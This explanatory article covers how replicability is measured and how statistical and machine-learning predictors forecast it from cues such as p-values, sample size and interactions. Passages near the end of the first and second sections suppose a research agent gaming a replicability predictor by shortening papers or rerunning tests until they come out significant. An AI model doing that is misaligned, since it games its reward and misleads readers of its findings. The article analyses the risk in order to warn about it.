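# Which surface cues drive machine predictions of replicability

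## How replicability is tested and predicted

A replicability predictor is a statistical or language model that estimates the chance that a published finding would hold up if researchers repeated the study. Most such predictors cover psychology, economics and neighbouring social sciences, where researchers have repeated enough experiments to train a model. They use cues, which are features of a paper or study such as a p-value, the number of participants, the journal or the word count. Some cues reflect how well the researchers did the work, while others only correlate with its quality, and an author can quickly change some of the latter without changing the research.

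### Running a study again

Direct replication means running a study again on new data with methods as close as possible to the original. Two related checks use the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) defines reproducing a result as repeating the same analysis on that data, and testing its robustness as applying other reasonable analyses to it.

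*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes how teams in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology replicated studies. Each team picked a study and one key result from it, asked the original authors for their materials, and wrote a protocol and an analysis plan. The team had the original authors review these documents and registered everything publicly before running the study. Afterwards, an analyst from outside the team redid the analysis. According to a University of Notre Dame news release, a single psychology replication takes 300 days on average.

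### Four statistical terms

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 students take a test. Half do a breathing exercise first, and they score five points higher on average than the other half.

The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. A p-value of 0.03 here means that a gap this large or larger would turn up in about 3 of every 100 such experiments if the exercise did nothing. It does not mean there is a 3% chance that the exercise does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is at most 0.05.

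Effect size measures how strong a relationship is, on a scale that can be compared across studies. Replication projects often convert effect sizes to a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. The square of r gives the share of variation that two variables have in common, so reducing r from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces that share from 16% to 4%.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given true size. If 100 laboratories each run an experiment with 90% power on a real effect, about 90 of them will get a significant result. Power depends heavily on the size of the effect. A study needs about 62 participants to have 90% power to detect an r of 0.4, and about 259 for an r of 0.2.

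An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. If an exercise adds ten points for anxious students and nothing for calm ones, exercise and anxiety interact. The five-point average gain across all students is a main effect.

### What counts as success

A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a significant effect (p at most 0.05) in the same direction as the original. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) use this criterion in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*. They concede that it is simplistic and often criticized, but scientists bet on the same criterion in earlier prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates.

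One problem with judging replications by statistical significance is the sharp cutoff. A replication with p = 0.04 passes and one with p = 0.06 fails, though their data may be almost the same. Colin Camerer, who co-authored a replication study of 18 economics experiments, described three of its seven failures as "near misses" in Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016), because the effects were large but fell short of conventional significance. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect size lies within the replication's confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the new data. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, so the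 original success contributes to the result. The significance criterion gave 49.3%, and it was the only one of the 13 that the team could apply to every paper.

Chance also limits every forecaster's accuracy. Altmejd and colleagues point out that if an effect is real and the replication has 90% power, even a perfect model, which correctly classifies the effect as real, will predict the replication's result correctly only 90% of the time. They estimate that the ceiling for their kind of data is probably below 90%. A model that is right 69% of the time has covered 38% of the distance from coin-flipping to perfect accuracy, but 48% of the distance to a 90% ceiling.

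In practice the ceiling may be lower still, because replicators usually calculate power from the original effect size, which tends to be too large. In the psychology project, the mean r fell from 0.403 in the originals to 0.197 in the replications. If a team sees an original r of 0.4 and recruits 62 participants for 90% power, but the true r is 0.2, the replication will succeed only about one time in three, although the effect exists. A forecaster who knew all this should predict failure, and would still be wrong about a third of the time.

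Chance alone does not explain the failures, however. The Open Science Collaboration successfully replicated 35 of the 97 significant original results it tested, but calculated that about 89 would have replicated if all 97 had been true and accurately estimated.

### Where the known outcomes come from

Building a predictor requires studies whose replication outcomes are already known, and a few large collaborations supply most of them. The psychology project repeated many studies once each, while Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested a few effects in many places, with 6,344 participants in all. *Many Labs 2* expanded that design to 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and a third Many Labs project added ten more effects. In economics, *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) covers experiments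 from two leading journals, each repeated with at least 90% power. A later team repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and Grens reported the results in *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success*.

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is the broadest of these efforts. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began funding it in 2019. Its organizers sampled claims from 3,900 papers in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to finance, and collected forecasts from people and machines alongside the replications.

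| Project | What the teams repeated | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 100 studies from three journals, 2008 | 35 of 97 positive results (36%) | Open Science Collaboration |
| Many Labs 1 | 13 effects, 36 samples | 10 (77%) | Klein and colleagues |
| Many Labs 2 | 28 findings, 125 samples | 15 (54%) | *Many Labs 2* |
| Economics | 18 experiments, 2011–2014 | 11 (61%) | *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* |
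| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 experiments, 2010–2015 | 13 (62%) | Grens |
| SCORE | 274 claims from 164 papers, 2009–2018 | 151 claims (55%) | Tyner and colleagues |

These rates can't be used to rank the fields, because each project chose its studies differently. The projects also don't sample science evenly. In the psychology project, the eligible studies that no team took on often required macaques, people with autism, eye trackers or brain scanners. SCORE's staff marked 1,500 papers as eligible for replication, and teams completed replications for 164. The known outcomes therefore over-represent studies that are cheap and easy to repeat, and a predictor that learns from them is trained on few studies of other kinds.

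### Building and scoring a predictor

Altmejd and colleagues followed the usual steps. They gathered 144 effects that had been retested in the psychology and economics projects and Many Labs 1 and 3, and kept the 131 with complete data, of which 56 had replicated and 75 had not. For each effect they recorded features such as sample size, p-value, effect size, whether the finding was an interaction, number of citations and length of the paper. They then fitted a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. A small tree might split studies by whether the sample exceeds some cutoff, split each group again by whether the finding is a main effect or an interaction, and assign a forecast to each of the four resulting groups. Other models use the text of the paper as input instead of hand-coded features.

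A flexible model can memorize the studies it was trained on, so researchers have to test it on others. Altmejd and colleagues divided their data into five parts, fitted the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with different divisions. They also registered forecasts for the 21 *Nature* and *Science* experiments before the replications took place, which is a harder test because nobody could adjust the model to fit the results. Holding studies back works only if the training and test sets don't overlap. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the training data of a text-based predictor. If copies of a paper end up in both sets, the model can score well by remembering that paper's result.

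Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a model predicts replication. In Altmejd and colleagues' data, a model that always predicts failure is right 57% of the time, though it can't distinguish studies that replicate from those that don't. Researchers commonly use two other measures.

AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen study that replicated above a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a predictor might give two studies that replicated scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two that failed scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The study that replicated has the higher score in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

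The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the baseline to beat. The four forecasts above have a Brier score of 0.21. Halving all four would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged but worsen the Brier score to 0.28. Unlike AUC, the Brier score also measures calibration. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 20% of the studies with a forecast of 0.2 should replicate.

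Noisy outcomes also limit how low the average Brier score can go. A forecaster who correctly gives studies a 90% chance of replicating will average 0.09 on them. Where the true chance is one in three, as with the overestimated effect above, the best possible average is 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was a public competition for automated predictors. For each claim, teams received the sentence or two that stated the result, details of the article and, where available, an effect size and a p-value. They returned a prediction between 0 and 1, and the Brier score determined the winners.

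### How few outcomes there are

The organizers could offer hundreds of replication outcomes for training, which is very little by the standards of machine learning. Altmejd and colleagues call their own data set "arguably too small", and the text-based predictor that Mottelson and Kontogiorgos examined was trained on 388 papers. *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* (Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo, 2026) describes the largest current collection, which holds over 1,000 coded and validated replications. According to the paper, the replicability of more than 95% of psychological research is unknown.

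Having few replicated studies makes it harder both to train a model and to test it. In training, chance correlations can look like real patterns. If a researcher codes 100 features that have no bearing on replication, about five will still correlate with the outcomes at p ≤ 0.05. In testing, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that the competition's last round used 41 completed replications. An accuracy of 70% on 41 studies is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from the mid-50s to the low 80s.

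### Paper length, and three claims about a cue

Discussions of cues often confuse three claims: that a cue correlates with replication, that a model uses the cue, and that changing the cue changes the chance of replication. Each claim needs its own evidence because one can be true without the others, as with paper length.

Altmejd and colleagues found that longer papers tend to replicate less well. Long papers may report more complicated designs, but the data cannot show whether this explains the pattern, and the researchers warn that their correlations do not identify causes.

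A model might not use length even though length correlates with replicability, because other features already carry the same information, or it might use length only because of a chance pattern in a few dozen training studies. Researchers can test whether a model uses length by removing the feature and measuring how much accuracy is lost (an ablation), or by changing the page count in the input and checking whether the score changes. Altmejd and colleagues list length among the features that improved their model beyond what the original p-value and effect size achieved.

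Shortening a paper should not make its finding more likely to replicate, because replicators will recruit new participants and run the same experiment whether the original paper fills eight pages or thirty. If the cut removes details of the procedure, it may even make a faithful replication harder. Length is a movable cue, meaning that an author can change it without changing the chance of replication. Altmejd and colleagues anticipated that if scientists all shortened their papers to raise their scores, without improving the science, length would gradually lose its predictive value.

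The gap between these claims matters most for a research agent, an AI system that designs, runs and writes up studies with little human help. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes one that took an online experiment with human participants from hypothesis to manuscript. Developers who wanted to reward an agent for replicable findings would wait most of a year for each real replication, whereas a predictor returns a score at once. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (2023), Brian Uzzi, who helped to build a text-based predictor, already recommends that human researchers run a paper through the algorithm before submitting it and rethink their approach if the score is low. A human author might do that once or twice per paper, but an agent in training could do it thousands of times. The reward would reinforce whatever raised the score, such as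 a larger sample or a shorter manuscript.

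## Why p-values near 0.05, small samples and interactions signal weak findings

A paper's p-value, its sample size and whether its finding is an interaction are all mathematically connected to the chance that the finding will replicate, whereas the paper's length is not. Statisticians can derive from a few assumptions how much each of these three cues should matter and when it stops being informative.

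### A coin flip at p = 0.05

The standard error of an estimate measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers reran the study with new participants. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the z-value, which determines the p-value. A z of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05, and a z of 2.58 to p = 0.01.

Suppose a study finds a z of exactly 1.96 (p = 0.05), and the true effect equals the estimate. If another team repeats the study with the same number of participants, its z-value is as likely to land above 1.96 as below. The replication succeeds only if its z-value is at least 1.96, so the chance of success is 50%. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) gives the same figure, in agreement with a 1992 calculation by Goodman. For an original result of z, the chance is Φ(z − 1.96), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies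 below a given value. The chance is 73% for p = 0.01 and 80% for p = 0.005.

Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, checked this kind of calculation by simulating experiments that compared two machine-learning classifiers on synthetic data. Berrar ran each experiment 1,000 times with fresh data, then made the true difference between the classifiers a little larger and ran it another 1,000 times. When the typical p-value was just under 0.05, about half the repetitions were significant. For 95% of them to be significant, the typical p-value had to be about 0.003. That cutoff is specific to the tests involved, and the bell-curve formula above would require about 0.0003.

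A researcher with a single result can't tell whether it is typical. In one of Berrar's comparisons, the better classifier won on 15 of 20 datasets on average, and 54% of the 1,000 repetitions were significant. In 90 repetitions, it won on 18 datasets (p = 0.0004). Someone who saw only one of those 90 and assumed it was typical would calculate a 99% chance of replication, when the real chance was 54%.

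### The winner's curse

The 90 lucky repetitions illustrate the winner's curse, the tendency of results selected for significance to overstate the true effect. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that the curse is especially severe when power is low, which is the main reason to distrust small samples.

With 25 participants, a correlation is significant only if the estimate is about 0.40 or more. If the true correlation is 0.2, about one study in six will find a significant result, and each of those will estimate the correlation to be at least twice its true value. With 400 participants, the threshold drops to 0.10, so nearly all studies of the same effect find a significant result, and their average estimate is close to 0.2. A significant result from the small study is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, even when the effect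 is real and the study was done properly.

Low power is common. Van Zwet and Goodman (2022) analysed 45,955 z-values from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical trials, in *How large should the next study be?*. They estimate that the median trial had a 15% chance of detecting its treatment's true effect, and that only 12% of trials had at least 80% power. Researchers usually plan for 80% or 90% power, but they assume effects larger than the true ones.

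### From a p-value to a chance of replication

The winner's curse pulls the chance of replication below 50% by an amount that depends on how large the true effects in a field usually are. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) models this in three steps. First, a study's true effect, z, comes from the distribution of true effects in its field, expressed in units of the study's standard error. Second, the study's estimate equals z plus random noise. Third, a journal publishes the study with a probability that depends on the size of the estimate.

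The chance that a published finding with a given p-value replicates in a new study of the same size is then:

r(p) = ∫ [1 − Φ(1.96 − z)] φ(c − z) g(z) dz ÷ ∫ φ(c − z) g(z) dz

Here c is the z-value that corresponds to p. The term in square brackets is the chance of a successful replication if the true effect is z. The next term, φ(c − z), is the height of the bell curve at c − z, and measures how readily a true effect of z would produce the observed result. The last term, g(z), is how common such effects are in the field, counting positive and negative ones equally. The formula therefore averages the chance of replication over all the effects that could have produced the result, with more weight on the more likely ones.

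Suppose half of a field's hypotheses are null, meaning that there is no effect, and its studies have 80% power to detect the rest. A result at exactly p = 0.05 is then about 2.4 times as likely to come from a study of a real effect as from a study of a null one. About 71% of such results are real, and the chance of replication is 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.025, or 57%, where 0.025 is the chance that a null effect gives a significant result in the required direction. In a second field, nine hypotheses in ten are null. The factor of 2.4 still applies, but only 21% of the results at p = 0.05 are real, and the chance of replication is 19%.

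Vu and Faridani estimated the distribution of true effects for three of the replication projects: the economics experiments, 73 of the psychology studies, and the *Nature* and *Science* experiments. They used only the original studies' results, assumed a particular family of distributions, and corrected for publication bias (journals' preference for significant findings). van Zwet and Goodman had earlier made the same kind of estimate for medicine, and *A large-scale in silico replication of ecological and evolutionary studies* (Yang, van Zwet and colleagues, 2024) did so for 88,218 effects in ecology and evolution. Neither of these two analyses corrected for publication bias.

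| Original p-value | If the estimate were exact | Economics | Psychology | Social science | Medicine | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.23 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.50 | – |
| p needed for a 0.80 chance | 0.005 | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | about 0.0001 | between 0.001 and 0.0001 |

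In all five fields, a result at p = 0.05 is more likely to fail than to succeed in a replication of the same size. Crossing the familiar thresholds also matters less than researchers tend to assume. In the three fields that Vu and Faridani studied, going from p = 0.10, which many papers call "marginally significant", to p = 0.05 raises the chance of replication by only three to six percentage points. An 80% chance requires a p-value hundreds of times smaller than 0.05, and between 10% and 33% of the original findings in their samples met that standard.

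A finding with a low chance of replicating can still be true. Vu and Faridani call an effect "near null" if a replication of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. In economics, a finding at p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near null. A failed replication raises that only to 21%, because small studies often miss real effects, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. In the social science experiments, a finding at p = 0.05 has a 76% chance of being near null. In medicine, van Zwet and Goodman estimate that a result at p = 0.05 has the right direction 93% of the time, but a replication would need more than 16 times the original sample to have an 80% chance of success.

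### Comparing the curve with real replications

These estimates depend on a model, so Vu and Faridani checked them against 70 replications that also had prediction-market prices. They adjusted the formula for the larger samples the replicators had planned. With the three fields weighted equally, the formula had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The formula's forecasts were also well calibrated, whereas the markets were somewhat too optimistic.

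The traders were academics who could read the papers, judge the theory and draw on their knowledge of the field. The formula used the original test statistic, the distribution of effects in the field and the replicators' rule for choosing a sample size. The two did about equally well, which suggests that the test statistic already contained much of the useful information traders could get about a study. The formula also provides a baseline for machine predictors. A model given the full text that forecasts no better than the formula may have learned little beyond the p-value.

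A gap of 0.004 on 70 studies is too small to show that the formula is better than the markets. In economics the formula scored clearly better, at 0.188 against 0.226, and in psychology both scored 0.243. In social science the markets scored better, at 0.190 against 0.217, so traders may have noticed something that the p-value doesn't capture. The psychology score is only slightly better than the 0.25 baseline, partly because chance in the replications limits how accurate any forecast can be.

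### Why sample size adds information

The p-value carries much of the signal, and larger samples already tend to produce smaller p-values, but sample size also helps determine what a given p-value implies about replicability. For an effect of a given size, more participants mean a smaller standard error, so the true effect spans more standard errors. A result at p = 0.05 is then less likely to come from a tiny effect that reached significance by luck.

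Vu and Faridani found this pattern across literatures. They applied a second method, with fewer assumptions about the distribution of effects, to 21,740 test statistics from 684 articles in leading economics journals. At p = 0.05, the chance of replication was 0.34 for randomized trials, which include large field experiments, and between 0.43 and 0.50 for three observational designs, which typically have much larger samples. Across these four designs and the three replication projects, the chance at p = 0.05 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the median sample size. The direction matches the theory, but the comparison covers only seven literatures, which differ in more than sample size.

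Within a single field, a small sample signals a weak finding only if researchers don't match sample size to effect size perfectly. If psychologists recruited 25 people only when they correctly expected a very large effect, a small sample would be no warning. Van Zwet and Goodman note that sample-size planning links sample size to effect size in medical trials, but their estimate of 15% median power suggests that the planning is often far off.

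### Publication bias and nudged p-values

In Vu and Faridani's model, publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour significant results) has no effect on the curve, although many researchers blame it for failed replications. If a journal accepts 90% of studies with p = 0.04 and 10% of studies with p = 0.40, studies with p = 0.04 will be overrepresented in print. But editors can't tell which of those studies reflect real effects, so they accept the same share of false positives as of true ones. The proportion of true effects among published studies with p = 0.04 is therefore the same as if the journal accepted everything.

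This holds only if publication depends on nothing but the size of the test statistic. If editors could also recognize implausible hypotheses, for example, the published studies at a given p-value would be better than the rejected ones. Publication bias also still affects estimates of the curve, because a sample with too many significant results makes a field's true effects look larger than they are. Yang and colleagues assumed no publication bias, so they treat their figures as upper bounds.

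Misreporting a p-value is different because it moves a study to a point on the curve where it doesn't belong. Vu and Faridani give the example of a researcher who reports a p-value of 0.06 as 0.049. The participants and the data are the same, so the chance of replication is still r(0.06), and the reported p-value is a movable cue. Since the curve is nearly flat in that region, the change would barely raise the predicted chance of replication from a predictor that followed the curve. It would raise the prediction a lot if the predictor had learned a sharp step at 0.05. Reporting 0.06 as 0.005 would raise the prediction substantially with either predictor.

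Vu and Faridani conclude that small adjustments that push p-values below 0.05 can't explain much of the low replicability in these fields. They note that economists have found more signs of p-hacking, or adjusting analyses until a result is significant, in studies that use instrumental variables (an observational method) than in randomized trials. But at p = 0.05, the instrumental-variable findings are more likely to replicate than those from the trials, which fits with their larger samples.

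### When the curve fails for a research agent

The curve describes the literature the data came from. A research agent's results can differ from that curve in two ways that may not be visible in the finished paper.

An agent can generate hypotheses with little effort, and they may be true less often than those of human psychologists. In the extreme case, it tests 100 hypotheses that are all null. Each test has a 0.5% chance of giving p < 0.005, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. If the agent writes up that result, the psychology curve gives it a 0.44 chance of replicating at p = 0.005, and more at smaller p-values, but the real chance is 0.025.

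A stricter p-value threshold doesn't solve the problem if the agent can run more tests. With 10,000 tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.00005 is again 39%. On the curve, such a result has a chance of replicating of 0.80 or more, but the real chance is still 0.025.

The number of tests is not what breaks the curve here. If the 100 hypotheses had come from the same pool as those in the psychology literature, the agent could publish only its significant results and the curve would still be right, because that is just publication bias. The trouble is that the pool contains more nulls. The base rate, meaning the share of tested hypotheses that are true, has a large influence in Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*. Their formula for the share of significant findings that replicate is:

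replication rate = [b × P₁ × P₂ + (1 − b) × α₁ × α₂] ÷ [b × P₁ + (1 − b) × α₁]

Here b is the base rate of true hypotheses, P₁ and P₂ are the power of the original and the replication, and α₁ and α₂ are their false-positive rates. They cite a survey of over 12,000 effect sizes in which the median power was about 36%. With that power in the original studies, 90% power in the replications and the usual 5% for both false-positive rates, the replication rate is 80% if half of all hypotheses are true and 43% if one in ten is.

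The other departure is to test the same hypothesis repeatedly and report the best attempt. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) uses an example about students to explain why this differs from testing many hypotheses and publishing only the ones that succeed. Students' true ability averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their observed score is their ability plus noise with the same standard deviation. A college admits everyone who scores above 0. For an admitted student with a score of 1, the best estimate of ability is 0.5, the same as if the college had no admission rule.

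In Yekutieli's second case, a school teacher makes predictions only from scores above 0, but every student has such a score, as if each had resat the exam until they passed. A score of 1 then implies an ability of only 0.10, because weak students also pass eventually. Selection here removes only bad scores, whereas in the first case, the college, it removes students. An agent that tests each hypothesis once and discards the failures is like the college. An agent that reruns an experiment until it works, or reports the best of several analyses of one effect, is like the school, and the curve will be too optimistic about its results.

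Ulrich and Miller calculate that running up to eight experiments on a null effect and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 34%, as does measuring ten moderately correlated outcomes and reporting whichever one is significant. Their title is less alarming because repeated attempts also make real effects easier to detect. In the case above where half of the hypotheses are true, allowing eight attempts at each lowers the replication rate from 80% to 68%, whereas the lower base rate reduces it to 43%.

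That result is only partly reassuring about agents, because a machine can easily make more than eight attempts. With unlimited attempts, every hypothesis eventually yields a significant result, whether or not it is true, so significance carries no information. The replication rate then falls to 48% if half of the hypotheses are true and to 14% if one in ten is, while the p-values in the papers look just as strong. A predictor that reads only the final paper can't correct for this unless the agent has to disclose every test it ran.

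### Why interactions need more data

Interactions need larger samples than most main effects, and they give researchers many more analyses to choose from. Gelman (2023) derives the first point with a short calculation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

In the breathing-exercise experiment, suppose half the students in each group are anxious and half are calm. There are N students, and σ is the standard deviation of their scores within each group. The average of n scores has variance σ²/n, and the variance of the difference between two averages is the sum of their variances.

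The main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 students each. Its variance is 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is the effect among anxious students minus the effect among calm ones. It involves four averages of N/4 students each, so its variance is 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving a standard error takes four times as many people. In a balanced two-by-two design, the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the sample for the same power. If the interaction is half as large, its standard error must be halved again, which brings the total to 16 times the sample.

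| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

The factor of 16 assumes, as in the first row, that a treatment works for everyone and only somewhat better for some. Gelman considers this a reasonable default in psychology and medicine, but it doesn't always hold. If an exercise adds ten points for anxious students and nothing for calm ones, the last row applies, and the interaction is as easy to detect as the main effect. In the comments on the post, Wittmann argued that 16 is too low because an interaction combines the measurement errors of two variables, which makes it look weaker in the data than it is.

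Other sources give different multipliers because they measure size differently. *Interaction analyses* (2019) gives a factor of 4 for an interaction half the size of the main effect and 16 for one a quarter of the size. It expresses effects as correlations, and on that scale Gelman's half-sized interaction is a quarter as large as the main effect, so both give 16. The methods blog Data Colada starts from a two-group study with 80% power, then adds a condition that is supposed to make the effect disappear. If researchers keep the same number of people in each of the four groups, the power to detect the interaction is 51%. If the new condition removes only 70% of the effect, a two-group study with 100 people has to become a four-group study with 800. In *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required sample also quadruples each time the interaction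 halves, from 664 participants for 0.6 standard deviations to 2,656 for 0.3 and 10,624 for 0.15.

An interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many people to test with the same power, and few researchers recruit that many. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for such an interaction. Significant estimates of the interaction are then, on average, more than three times the true value. This exaggeration, called the winner's curse, also makes replications more likely to fail. A team that used the average significant estimate to plan a replication with 90% power would have only about a 15% chance of success, even though the interaction exists.

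An interaction at p = 0.05 is therefore usually less likely to replicate than a main effect with the same p-value. It is reasonable for a predictor to score interactions lower even after accounting for the p-value, and interactions have replicated less often than main effects.

Interactions also give researchers more chances to find a significant result by luck. An experiment may have one main effect of interest, but it has a possible interaction for every trait recorded. If researchers recorded 20 unrelated traits and none of them matters, the chance that at least one interaction has p < 0.05 is 64%. Data Colada speculates that the most likely reason so many small interaction studies have worked is p-hacking, in which researchers find a split of the sample that gives a significant result after the main analysis fails. Its second guess is that researchers conclude that two groups differ because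 the effect is significant in one and not in the other, without testing the difference itself. Gelman describes interactions in weak research as a way to declare success when the main effect doesn't appear. He cites a claim that menstrual cycles affect women's political attitudes, in which the effect depended on whether the women had partners.

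## Models built on coded features of a study

Statistical theory suggests that p-values, sample sizes and interactions help predict replicability, but it can't show how much they help in real papers or whether other features help too. Altmejd and colleagues estimated both by training a random forest on 131 pairs of original studies and replications. Later teams have tried to extract similar features automatically.

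### A random forest trained on 131 replications

The team collected as many features as it could and deliberately offered no theory of which ones should matter. It recorded the statistics of the original result, the paper's length and citations, the number of authors, and how they paid participants. It also recorded features of the planned replication, such as the seniority of the replication team and whether the study would take place in the same country as the original. All of these features were known before the replications ran.

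Researchers must choose a random forest's settings, in this case how many randomly picked features a tree may consider at each split. Tuning the settings and measuring accuracy on the same studies inflates the accuracy, so the team used nested cross-validation. They held back a fifth of the studies for scoring, chose the settings by ten-fold cross-validation on the rest, and repeated this until they had 100 scores. They also used those scores to pick the random forest over other kinds of model, so they warn that the scores may be somewhat too good.

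The abstract gives a cross-validated AUC of 0.77 and an accuracy of 70%, while the results section gives medians across the 100 runs of 0.79 and 69%. With 131 studies, the difference is too small to matter. At a cutoff of 50%, the forest classified 80% of the failed replications correctly but only 56% of the successful ones, so most of its accuracy came from spotting failures. A linear model, which adds up a fixed contribution from each feature, reached a median AUC of 0.72 with the same information.

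### What the trees split on

Altmejd and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how often the trees selected it. Post-hoc power, p-value and effect size ranked highest. Post-hoc power is the power the original study would have had if the true effect were exactly as large as its estimate. It follows directly from the p-value, so it adds no information beyond the p-value.

The team describes all three features as transformations of one another. Strictly, effect size adds information, because it and the p-value together determine the sample size. A model given both therefore has the sample size too, even if nobody enters it. For a simple correlation with p = 0.01, an r of 0.4 implies about 40 participants, and an r of 0.2 implies about 165.

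This overlap makes the ranking hard to interpret. When several features carry the same information, trees divide their splits among them, so each feature looks less important than the information they share. Counting splits also favours features with many possible cutoffs, such as p-values. The "interaction" feature made the top ten even though it is a yes-or-no feature, which a tree can split only once on any branch.

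Importance also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the forecast. A small sample could lower the forecast on one branch of a tree and raise it on another, and both splits would count towards the importance of sample size. To find the direction, the team fitted a LASSO, a regression that shrinks the weights of weak features to zero, and then put the remaining features into an ordinary logistic regression. A feature can have a positive weight in that regression even though it lowers the forest's forecast for almost every study. When Altmejd and colleagues' work is cited as evidence that long papers replicate less well, the direction comes from the regression.

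The raw outcomes behind most of this data set help to show what the trees had to work with. The Open Science Collaboration broke down the results of its 97 replications of significant findings, and subtracting its subgroups from one another gives the second row here:

| Original finding | Replicated |
|---|---|
| p below 0.001 | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| p from 0.001 to 0.02 | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| p from 0.02 to 0.04 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
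| p above 0.04 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Main or simple effect | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| Interaction | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Cognitive psychology | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| Social psychology | 14 of 55 (25%) |

In this sample, a p-value just under 0.05 predicted poor replicability, but hardly more so than a p-value of 0.01. The clear change in replication rates came at 0.001. The groups are small, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the pattern fits the theoretical curve, which is nearly flat around 0.05.

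Contrary to what theory would suggest, studies with larger samples replicated slightly less often. The rank correlation between sample size and replication success was −0.15, which is weak enough to be chance. A likely explanation is the difference between subfields. Cognitive psychologists often test the same people under every condition, which gives high power with few participants. Their median samples were roughly 20 to 40, against about 75 in social psychology, and their findings replicated twice as often. A predictor that compared raw sample sizes across the two subfields could learn to associate small samples with successful replication.

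### What happens when features are removed

Altmejd and colleagues retrained the forest without certain groups of features. Dropping the labels for economics, social psychology and cognitive psychology made almost no difference. The same was true when they dropped every feature of the replication, such as the team's seniority.

The design of a replication may still matter despite the second result. Nearly all the replicators planned for high power, so the model had little variation in power to learn from. Replicators also recruited more people when the original effect was weak, and weak effects fail to replicate more often, which may have hidden the benefit of a larger sample.

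A random forest that used only the original p-value and effect size did worse than the forest with every feature, and about as well as the linear model with every feature. Its AUC was therefore about 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full forest, so all the other features, including interactions and page counts, added only about 0.07. The team cautions that accuracy varied a lot between runs, so even this gain is uncertain.

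Social and cognitive psychology had very different replication rates, but the random forest did not need the subfield labels because other features already separated the two. Original effects averaged an r of 0.33 in social psychology and 0.47 in cognitive psychology, and their p-values averaged 0.017 and 0.010, respectively.

### Interactions as a sign of subfield

In Altmejd and colleagues' data, eight of the 41 studies of interactions replicated (20%), compared with 48 of the other 90 (53%). This is one of the largest gaps for any single feature, but part of it comes from combining different projects. The Open Science Collaboration also counted eight successes among its own interactions, so the other projects probably contributed very few interactions and many successful main effects. Within the Collaboration's psychology project alone, the gap is 25 percentage points instead of 34.

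Interactions were also more common in social psychology (44% of tests) than in cognitive psychology (27%). Since 64 of the replications were in social psychology, about 28 of the 41 interaction studies came from that field, compared with about 36 of the other 90 studies. An interaction finding is therefore probably from social psychology. If something else about the field lowers replication rates, such as smaller true effects, a model can attribute some of the reduction to interactions.

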